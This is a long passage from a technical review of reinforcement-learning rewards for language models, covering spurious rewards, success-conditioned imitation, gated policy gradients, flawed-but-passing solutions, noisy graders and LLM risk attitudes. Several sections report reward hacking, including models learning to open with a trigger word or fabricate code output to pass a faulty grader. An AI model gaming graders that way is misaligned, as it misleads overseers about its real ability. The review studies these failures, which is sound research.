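Differences between runs explain much of the conflict. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train successive versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, with eight runs per version. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average, but that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve versions from the later stage of the model's original training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10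 points for only three.

A rise in average accuracy does not prove that the average update was biased. A run that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5, so random drift may raise the average. The OLMo 3 model that started at 86% had far more room to fall than to rise. This can't explain every result, but it makes both gains from weak starting points and large losses from strong ones less surprising.

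The starting model also matters because the same random rewards can have very different effects depending on what the model can already almost do. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its first stage of training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. Over 16 pairs of runs on the later version's rollouts, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. On the earlier version's rollouts, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5, although the later version's best run reached 80%.

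In another test, they replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random rewards apparently brought out a way of answering that the instruction had already suggested. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without training. That is almost as much as random rewards added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt.

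Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only accurate rewards gave Qwen models steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains from false rewards to answers stored in the model. Mao and colleagues' results on new problems mean that memorization cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* instead emphasizes how well the model can already do the task given several attempts.

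## Learning rules that keep successes and discount failures

Clipping drops a gamble's losses only once the policy has moved far enough, but some other methods drop every failure on purpose. Developers sample many attempts, keep the successes and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives examples from language-model training, tool use and robotics. With pass-or-fail rewards, these methods make the worse gamble less likely, even though the training data contain all of a gamble's wins and none of its losses.

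### Imitating attempts that passed

Imitation raises the log-probability of every token in the passing attempts. REINFORCE without a baseline does the same, because a failure with reward 0 produces no update. Russo proves that one small imitation step on fresh attempts points along the gradient of the success rate. Its length is that of the REINFORCE step divided by the success rate, a factor developers can absorb into the step size.

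In practice, developers usually take many steps on the same set of successes. The model then approaches a fixed target, in which each action's probability equals its share of the successes:

new π(a) = π(a) · q(a) / p

Here q(a) is the action's pass rate and p is the policy's overall pass rate. Suppose a gamble passes 40% of the time, a safe action passes 50% of the time, and the policy initially chooses each equally often. The gamble then makes up half of the attempts but only 44% of the successes, because its more frequent failures are left out of the data. If the developers collect fresh attempts and repeat the procedure, the gamble's share falls to 39%, and after 21 rounds it is below 1%. Extra training passes over one batch do not push the policy beyond each action's share of that batch's successes, whereas repeated REINFORCE passes without clipping would make it choose one action every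 time.

Russo proves that an exact fit never lowers the success rate, and gives a formula for the gain. In a single choice, the relative improvement equals

(standard deviation of the actions' pass rates / their mean)²

with each action weighted by how often the policy picks it. In the example this is (0.05/0.45)², or 1.2%, so the success rate rises from 45% to 45.6%. The improvement also equals a measure of how far the policy has moved, the χ² divergence. Developers could therefore estimate it from the old and new probabilities without collecting new attempts.

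The formula also shows that imitation can be too cautious. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. If both are chosen equally often at first, a full round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. With enough data, counting successes would have identified the better action.

The choice of which successes to keep can still favour a gamble that passes less often overall. In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, the gamble passes 10% of hard prompts and 45% of middling ones, while the safe way passes 0% and 60%. If developers pool all the successes, a policy that gambles half the time shifts to gambling 48% of the time. If they instead keep the same number of successes from each prompt, gambles make up all the kept attempts on hard prompts and 43% of those on middling ones. A model that cannot tell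 the prompts apart then shifts to gambling 71% of the time. Keeping equal numbers weights each prompt by 1/p, where p is its pass rate, and MaxRL approximates this weighting.

### Where to set the bar

When rewards are graded, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Russo describes marking each attempt as a success with probability equal to its reward, which preserves the original objective. In the running example of a sure 0.5 against a 40% chance of 1, the safe action succeeds half the time under this conversion. The table compares it with two fixed thresholds after one full round of imitation, starting from even odds.

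| What counts as success | Gamble qualifies | Safe action qualifies | New probability of gambling | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with probability equal to the reward | 40% | 50% | 44% | 0.456 |
| Reward of at least 0.5 | 40% | 100% | 29% | 0.471 |
| Reward of at least 1 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |

With the bar at 1, the policy puts all its probability on the gamble after a single round, because only gambles qualify. The average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Later rounds cannot reverse this, since the policy no longer tries the safe action and would discard its results if it did. More attempts per round would not help either. The problem lies in the pass-or-fail label, since REINFORCE applied to the same label would also favour the gamble.

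A bar of 0.5 works better than the faithful conversion because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo shows that the gain from a substitute criterion, divided by the gain from the faithful one, is the product of two factors. The first is how many times more the actions' success rates vary, relative to their mean, under the substitute than under the faithful criterion. The second is the correlation between the substitute success rates and the true mean rewards. The factors are 3.9 and +1 with a bar of 0.5, and 9 and −1 with a bar of 1. The bar of 1 therefore changes the policy most, but in the wrong direction.

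The same reversal appears in a larger example with 100 actions, one of which reliably gives rewards near 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, with rewards that average 0.5 and bunch near 0 and 1. With a bar of 0.8, the reliable action qualifies 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitation favours the reliable action. Raising the bar to 0.99 cuts these rates to 1.5% and about 6%, so imitation then favours the volatile actions. Russo finds that as the bar rises, the true average reward first increases and then falls.

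### Asking for a high return

Another family of methods trains on both failures and successes but has the model imitate only the successes when it acts. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward, or return, that the attempt went on to earn. A user then specifies a high return, and the model chooses actions like those in past attempts that earned it.

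Paster and colleagues built their gambling task to expose the flaw in this approach. The data come from a policy that picks each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time and an average of −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5 overall. The other gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. A model asked for a return of 1 picks the first gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, and averages −0.17.

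The model learns which actions usually preceded a return of 1, and a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. The size of the losses doesn't affect that fraction, so the model would choose the gamble just as often if it lost 6,000 instead of 6. But if the data contained nine of these gambles for every safe choice, the model would gamble 82% of the time.

Russo attributes failures of this kind to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. That is right when the user asks for a return that only a gamble can reach, as with the bar at 1 in the running example, but it fits the request for a return of 1 less well. The three actions have a 0%, 50% and 100% chance of earning exactly 1. These chances rank the actions in the same order as their mean rewards, and their correlation with the means is above 0.99. The model improves on its data, whose average is about −2.2,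 but falls short mainly because one round of imitation changes the policy only a little. A second round with fresh data would halve the odds of the gamble relative to the safe action, but these methods usually learn from a fixed dataset and stop after one round.

Paster and colleagues also prove when a model of this kind can reliably deliver what a user asks for. Selecting the attempts that reached the goal must not change the apparent behaviour of the environment. Formally, for every history of situations and actions,

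P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, goal reached)

The gambling task violates this condition because the gamble always wins in the selected attempts. Text generation without tools satisfies it because the next situation is the old text plus the chosen token. The condition matters for agents whose tools, opponents or users behave unpredictably.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return that an attempt happened to earn with the average return of similar attempts. It works in three stages:

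1. A network sorts the attempts into clusters. Training rewards it when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions and penalizes it when the cluster helps to predict what the environment does next, so the clusters should reflect choices and not luck.
2. The software labels every attempt with the average return of its cluster.
3. A model learns to predict actions from the situation and that average.

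In the gambling task, each cluster can contain the attempts that took the same action, and the clusters' average returns are then 1, −2.5 and −5. Requesting a return of 1 therefore leads only to the safe action. ESPER earned the full 1.0, while the Decision Transformer earned −0.02.

Paster and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a tile of 128. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games, a method that estimates the value of each action won 70%, and ESPER won 81%. The Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million steps of data than when trained on 5% of them.

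In Connect Four, half of the data came from a player that only stacked pieces in the rightmost column, which wins quickly if the opponent fails to block. The opponent had a 20% probability of failing to block there. ESPER learned to win almost every game, with an average score of 0.99 out of 1.

ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings. Its clusters also have to separate skill from luck. If winning and losing gambles ended up in different clusters, the original error would return.

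### Boosting rare successes on purpose

Imitation gives every failure a weight of zero, however likely the action was. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposes a rule that discounts failures according to how rarely the policy takes the action. It multiplies each REINFORCE term by a gate between 0 and 1:

update = σ(A · ℓ / η) · A · ∇ log π, with ℓ = −log π and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

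Here A is the advantage, π is the probability of the sampled action, and ℓ is its surprisal, which is large for unlikely actions. Osband calls the product A · ℓ "delight". The temperature η sets how sharply the gate opens and closes, and Osband fixes it at 1. A rare success opens the gate almost fully and a rare failure almost closes it. For a common action, the gate stays near one half whatever the result.

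The argument for this asymmetry is that the policy learns little from another failure of an action it already rarely takes. A rare success may be a discovery, and making it more likely also gives the policy more chances to learn from it. When rewards are fixed and only one of many answers is right, rare failures also add noise. Osband proves that, in a symmetric version of this problem, the gate reduces the noise without changing the average direction.

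Across several problems, the gate does change the average direction. Osband presents this as an advantage, because REINFORCE concentrates on problems the policy already solves. Without a baseline, the gate weights a percentage point of improvement up to twice as heavily on a hard problem as on a nearly solved one. This is a milder form of the same kind of reweighting as GRPO's division by the spread.

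The reported gains are substantial, but they come from small models. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the program's only feedback was whether its guess was right, and the method closed roughly half the gap between REINFORCE and ordinary training with full labels. When a small transformer had to reverse a sequence, the method's lead over REINFORCE, PPO and another method grew with sequence length and the number of symbols. It was never the worst method in 84 runs on simulated control problems. In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, Osband (2026) also reports large gains with stale data and calls the rule "deliberately biased".

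### What the gate does to a gamble

Suppose the policy takes an action with probability 0.01, and its advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The surprisal is 4.6. At temperature 1, the gate is 0.990 after a win and 0.0099 after a loss, so the average weight on the action is

0.5 × 0.990 − 0.5 × 0.0099 = +0.49

REINFORCE gives the gamble an average weight of 0, whereas a rule that discounts failures gives it a positive one. That weight shrinks as the gamble becomes more common, and is +0.17 at a probability of one half. It stays above zero as long as the policy gives both actions some probability, so training keeps moving toward a gamble that is no better than the safe action.

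Such a rule can also keep a policy gambling when the gamble is the worse choice. In the running example, with the policy's average reward as the baseline, a policy that starts by gambling 1% of the time increases its gambling rate to about 43% on average and stays there. A policy that starts at 90% falls to the same level. REINFORCE would drive both rates toward zero.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. In the earlier disaster example, a reckless action usually earns slightly more than the safe one but gives −100 once in a hundred tries. When the policy is reckless half the time, a disaster has an advantage near −100, so its gate is effectively zero. Under the average update, the policy settles at choosing the reckless action about two thirds of the time. Unlike most of the distortions in GRPO, this bias has a fixed direction, because a gate that increases with the advantage always gives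 a win more weight than an equally large loss.

The result depends on the scale of the rewards and the choice of baseline, neither of which changes the direction of the average REINFORCE update. Osband points out that doubling every reward doubles the delight, which pushes the gate toward a hard threshold, and recommends advantages with a magnitude of about 1.

### Tests with noisy rewards

Osband tested noisy rewards in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, not in the paper that introduced the rule. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* calls the problem a "gambling pathology" and uses the MNIST task again. Whenever the program guessed the digit 0, the software added random noise with a mean of zero to its reward, whether or not the guess was right. The noise made guessing 0 a gamble but didn't change its average reward.

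Osband found that the gated rule still beat REINFORCE while the noise had a standard deviation below 1, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Near 1, the gated rule collapsed, while REINFORCE got worse gradually. At that level, a wrong guess of the digit 0 earns more than the reward for a right answer about 16% of the time. When the noise affected every digit equally, the two rules got worse together. The damage therefore came from one action being a gamble, meaning that its reward was noisier than the others'.

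The slot machine from the same paper shows why. One arm always pays $1, and the jackpot arm has a 1-in-100 chance of paying $50. If the policy pulls the jackpot arm 1% of the time, REINFORCE gives those pulls an average weight of about −0.5. The gate keeps the full weight of each win but removes about 99% of the weight of each loss, raising the average to +0.48.

A variant called the Kondo gate skips the gradient computation for samples with low delight, keeping only the top 3% in one setting. A lucky jackpot on a rare action would rank near the top, and the losses would drop out. Osband acknowledges that such a gate can also discard useful evidence from rare catastrophic failures.

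*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* includes a different noise test on the sequence-reversal task. The software replaced an attempt's reward with a coin toss in 1% of cases, and the gated rule still reached a lower error than the competing methods. But this noise affected all attempts at the same rate, so the test is weak evidence about how the rule handles gambles. Osband names "false delight" as the rule's main failure mode, which occurs when lucky rewards, grading errors or exploited flaws in the scoring look like discoveries.

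Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, prove that the gated rule reaches the best action in bandits, and that it can escape from a policy stuck on a worse action much faster than plain policy gradient. In one example with three actions, plain policy gradient needed more than 7,000 steps to escape. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the proof applies the gate to each action's exact mean advantage, after the wins and losses of a gamble have cancelled. In training, the gate acts on one sampled reward at a time, before any averaging.

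Mei and Osband also give a counterexample without random rewards. An action earns +10 in one situation and −100 in another, and the two situations are equally common. A single parameter sets the action's probability in both, so the policy cannot respond differently to them and the action is effectively a gamble. Always declining would earn 0. Plain policy gradient learns to stop taking the action, but the gated rule continues to take it about 12% of the time, for an average reward of about −5. Mei and Osband treat the example as a limit of the theory, not a reason to avoid the method. On MNIST, a network with shared parameters still recovered from bad starting points faster with the gate than without it.

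Osband suggests clipping the advantages and capping the surprisal as safeguards. Capping the surprisal at 1 would reduce the average weight in the ±1 example from +0.49 to +0.23, which still favours the gamble. Clipping the advantages at 1 would not fix the disaster example, because a loss of 100 would then count as a loss of 1. Osband concludes that telling a discovery from a lucky draw requires results from several trials or a learned model of the reward. ESPER applies the same principle by averaging the returns of similar attempts before the model learns which ones to imitate.

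## Experiments on lucky answers and on learned risk-taking

If a gamble's losses cancel its wins, training should gradually replace lucky answers with soundly reasoned ones. Researchers have looked for this change mainly in mathematics, where a second model can judge the reasoning in each solution, and they disagree about how large it is. Fewer studies measure risk-taking itself, and they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

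### Whether sound reasoning gains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend the view that luck averages out. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. They assume that correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a proportion c of the attempts reason correctly, the average advantages under GRPO in large groups are

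correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more likely. This is the sign argument for pass-or-fail rewards, applied to two broad ways of answering, and it needs neither large groups nor the division by σ.

The assumption is plausible for flawed reasoning as a whole, but a particular shortcut can be an exception. Suppose 30% of attempts reason correctly and pass 90% of the time, 50% are careless and pass 10% of the time, and 20% use an invalid shortcut that passes 80% of the time. Flawed attempts then pass only 30% of the time on average, so the assumption holds. But the shortcut's pass rate is above the overall rate of 48%, so training reinforces it too. Its share of attempts starts to fall only when careless attempts have become rare enough that the overall pass rate exceeds 80%.

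Wen and colleagues accept that a model may have biases that lead it to right answers for wrong reasons, and that training could reinforce them. They note that the proof still works if "correct" and "flawed" are replaced with "long" and "short", and they use this to explain why answers grow longer during training. The theorem implies that training reinforces any trait correlated with passing, whether or not it improves the reasoning.

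To test their view, Wen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. On this measure the base model catches up as K grows, which has led some researchers to conclude that training adds no new reasoning ability. But luck inflates Pass@K when K is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. On this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set with many physics questions.

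They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps the model passed most easy questions nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning. Such flaws are hard to remove because training makes flawed reasoning less likely only when it leads to a wrong answer, and when every rollout in a group passes, every advantage is zero.

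These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand. The trained model scored well even when a solution counted only if every verdict was favourable. Still, a judge trained on long, explicit solutions might be biased toward the trained model's style and mark a terse but valid solution as incomplete.

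### Flawed solutions that pass

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had less encouraging results when they studied flawed positives, which are solutions with a right answer but at least one invalid step. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30%. If that share stays at 30%, a model whose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% goes from 6 flawed positives per hundred attempts to 18.

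Mroueh's analysis of GRPO would predict a constant share, because in that analysis every passing answer to a prompt becomes more likely by the same factor. The mix of prompts may also hide some progress. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved. Training produces new successes on such problems, and these could offset a falling share elsewhere. The two teams also used different models and judges, which could explain some of the disagreement.

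Lucky guesses make up an unknown part of the 30%. Some flawed positives may instead come from a model skipping steps because it remembers the answer. Judges also disagree about what counts as a flaw, and Ding and colleagues found that several models flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

Their remedy gives a fully correct solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive 0. A flawed positive then has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber fully correct solutions in its group, and a negative advantage once fully correct solutions outnumber wrong answers. Training with this reward reduced the share of flawed positives and improved scores on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. In a preliminary run, treating flawed positives as wrong from the start slowed early progress but gave better results later. Flawed positives therefore seem to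 help a weak model find answers but hold back a stronger one. The extra judging can also cause problems. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out uncertain steps.

### A proposed remedy for reinforced guesses

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO amplifies guesses, partly because about 56% of the problems in MATH, a standard training set, have answers from a limited range. They say a model that always answered "2" would get 2.69% of these problems right. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of problems, but the paper mistakenly gives this figure as the accuracy of a model that guesses at random among those ten, which would be right only about 2% of the time.

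Problems with limited answers are also most common at the easiest level, at 69%, compared with 46% at the hardest. GRPO gives a pass its largest advantages on problems the model rarely solves, so limited answers and large advantages coincide less often than the argument implies.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, SignBalance, which gives every pass the same advantage and scales the failures' advantages to match. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on MATH and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions. The table gives the average over all eight and the result on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions.

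| Training | AQuA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.89% | 33.02% |
| GRPO | 29.53% | 34.24% |
| Dr. GRPO | 25.98% | 34.23% |
| RLOO | 30.71% | 34.75% |
| DAPO | 36.22% | 36.27% |
| SignBalance | 35.43% | 36.61% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model and a harder selection of tests, SignBalance averaged 43.78% and GRPO 42.80%.

The gains are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it. In a group with both passes and failures, SignBalance divides the mean-centred advantages by the group's failure rate, so only the weight on each prompt changes. In mixed groups of sixteen, one extra percentage point of success has an average weight of about 1.05 when the success rate is 5% and 10.7 when it is 95%. Under GRPO, the weight is about 3.3 in both cases. More weight on easy prompts could discourage a habit of guessing that helps only on hard ones, but SignBalance does not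 distinguish guesses from reasoning.

Dividing by the group's spread does not seem to be the cause. Dr. GRPO removes the division, but its average was no better than GRPO's and its AQuA score was lower. DAPO keeps the division and scored slightly higher than SignBalance on AQuA. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that gives every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other rollouts. This rule removes the extra credit for a lone pass, which they object to, but its AQuA accuracy was only 29.92%, barely above GRPO's.

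The explanation also fits poorly with the training data. MATH problems ask for a written answer, so training on them cannot directly reward guessing among lettered options. In the two examples that Wang and colleagues print, the GRPO model worked out the right answer but then chose the wrong letter, which doesn't show a habit of lucky guessing.

Part of the difference may also be chance. AQuA has 254 test questions, so the gap between SignBalance and GRPO is 15 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Wang and colleagues also chose which version of the model to report from each run by its average score on these same tests. SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO on three multiple-choice tests for most of the training, so a single lucky version probably doesn't explain the gap, but the whole run could have been lucky. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have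 not measured how much the models' reasoning improved.

### Graders that pass wrong answers

Mistakes by the grader can also make a bad attempt succeed. Suppose a grader passes wrong answers with probability f and rejects right ones with probability m, regardless of anything else in the answer. A way of acting that truly succeeds with probability q then earns an average reward of

f + J · q, where J = 1 − f − m

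*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign of J decides the direction of training. Suppose a gamble truly succeeds 40% of the time and a safe action 50%. With f and m both at 20%, the recorded averages are 44% and 50%, so training still discourages the gamble, though the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If J is zero, the two averages are equal and training favours neither action. With f and m both at 60%, J is −0.2, so the gamble averages 60% − 8% = 52% and the safe action 60% − 10% = 50%, and training favours the gamble.

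Rad and colleagues checked this by corrupting the test results while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that, when J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. Training runs are finite, however, so slower learning can still leave a model with a lower score when training stops. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the scores in this experiment as 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 with accurate tests.

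Another experiment in the survey bears on whether luck cancels across prompts. It reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so extra rollouts on those questions could not correct the error. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. The correctly scored questions must have outweighed the reversed ones. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, so a positive J did not prevent collapse in every model.

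Random errors also lower the level at which the success rate settles when training penalizes departures from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves this and extends Mroueh's formula to this case. In the earlier example, with a penalty strength of 1, one round of exact optimization raised a 5% success rate to 84%. With f and m at 20%, the same round would raise it only to 18%. False passes widen the spread of rewards on a hard prompt, so dividing by the spread no longer magnifies the rare true passes.

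If the error rates f and m are known, subtracting f from the recorded reward and dividing by J gives a number that equals the true reward on average. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate a reward model's error rates and correct the updates for them. Accuracy improved by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, subtracting the group's mean already removes f, so correcting the mean-centred advantages only makes the steps larger. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the experimental setup. Gupta and Joshi note that these experiments left out clipping, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points in a short test.

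The correction assumes that errors do not depend on how an answer looks. A grader that is more lenient toward gambles can reverse the ranking with far fewer errors. If it never passes a failed safe attempt but passes more than a sixth of failed gambles, the 40% gamble has a recorded pass rate above 50%, and training favours it. If the policy gambles half the time, errors on just over 5% of all attempts are enough to reverse the ranking.

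Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such patterns by training two models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty grader:

- Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. The same was true when the grader rejected right answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.
- When the grader accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, and learning stopped early.
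- When it passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, mostly kept reasoning correctly and stopped improving too soon.
- When the word was "python", the models learned to write code that they could not run and then made up its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even though few answers had contained the word at first.

Gupta and Joshi report that a word that fooled the grader only half the time did not spread, because it gave too small an advantage. This follows from the sign argument whenever other answers pass more often. Whether a policy finds such a flaw at all can also depend on chance. In another experiment in the survey, with a language model as the grader, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

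Flaws in ordinary tests may do less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks using their original tests, about three for each task, and compared it with a model trained using about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests passed some wrong programs every time, so this luck could not average out on a given task. These tests raised the recorded reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain in ability. But after 400 steps, the model trained on them was only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, with 95% confidence that the gap was no more than 0.75 points. The differences were similarly small for two other small models.

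About half of the suspicious passes were wrong programs, and the rest came from problems with the extra tests. Their share of the reward did not grow during training. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different and showed no sign of deliberate exploitation, so there was probably no common trick that training could spread across tasks. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length.

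Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to which outputs gain probability. In their simplified setting, overrating a poor output usually does no harm if its reward stays below the policy's average, and underrating a mediocre output can speed up learning. For example, the earlier policy spends 60% of its attempts on a hopeless approach, 30% on a gamble worth 0.4 and 10% on a safe action worth 0.5. With correct rewards, the gamble's logit initially rises about twice as fast as the safe action's. If the grader wrongly gives every gamble 0, the gamble's logit falls and the safe action's rises faster than before.

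Shang and colleagues also found that partial credit can slow learning when a model starts out much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. This may be why Ding and colleagues' model eventually did better when flawed solutions didn't get full credit.

### Risk attitudes before and after training

None of these experiments measures whether a model has become more willing to take risks. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) came closer in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave language models a 13-item questionnaire that financial advisers use to assess clients, on which a higher score means more tolerance for risk. They also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for a standard mathematical rule that would predict each model's choices. The table shows the results for two families of models.

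| Model | Further training | Risk score | Choices the best rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.76 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | To follow instructions | 25.64 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | On answers from a reasoning model | 24.92 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 26.92 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | To follow instructions | 22.72 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | On mathematics | 27.84 | 73.7% |

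All six scores fall in the questionnaire's average range. The instruction-following models are slightly more cautious than their base models, and their choices are more predictable. These results don't support the fear that further training makes models gamble, but they are also poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because the table doesn't compare any model immediately before and after it. Developers usually combine several methods to produce an instruction-following model. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model, but trained it to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, which had undergone reinforcement learning.

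The questionnaire also doesn't separate a taste for risk from a preference for higher average winnings. One item offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The average winnings are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A model that only maximized average winnings would choose the 5% chance and get the highest risk score for this item. A higher score after reinforcement learning would therefore not show that lucky wins had distorted the training. Lotteries with equal averages are a better test, because unbiased training favors neither option. Wang, Li and Chen include such pairs in their lottery choices.

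The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the type of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.92 when the prompt encouraged caution and 44.60 when it encouraged boldness. A small change in a model's score after training might therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave under the instructions of a real task.

Wang, Li and Chen also trained models to make the choices of an imaginary person with a chosen attitude to risk. One method trained the model to copy that person's choices, and another, direct preference optimization, trained it to prefer them to the alternatives. Both methods used labelled choices rather than rewards for winning lotteries. With direct preference optimization, the models matched a strongly risk-seeking person's choices on 94% to 98% of new lotteries. The experiment shows that training can make a model seek risk when the labels favour risk, but it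 didn't test whether chance wins would have the same effect.

Hypothetical lotteries are also very different from the choices facing an agent that might delete a file or retry a payment without knowing whether the first attempt went through. Such an agent has to estimate the odds itself, and its losses may never be counted in the reward. Bereket and Leskovec's overconfident forecasts are closer to a learned gamble, because the models' rewards depended on uncertain outcomes, but a forecast doesn't change the events it predicts. When Wang, Li and Chen trained models on lotteries, the models' questionnaire answers changed most for financial risks and much less for risks in health, ethics, recreation and social life. A test with lotteries could therefore miss a habit of gambling that a model had learned while writing code.
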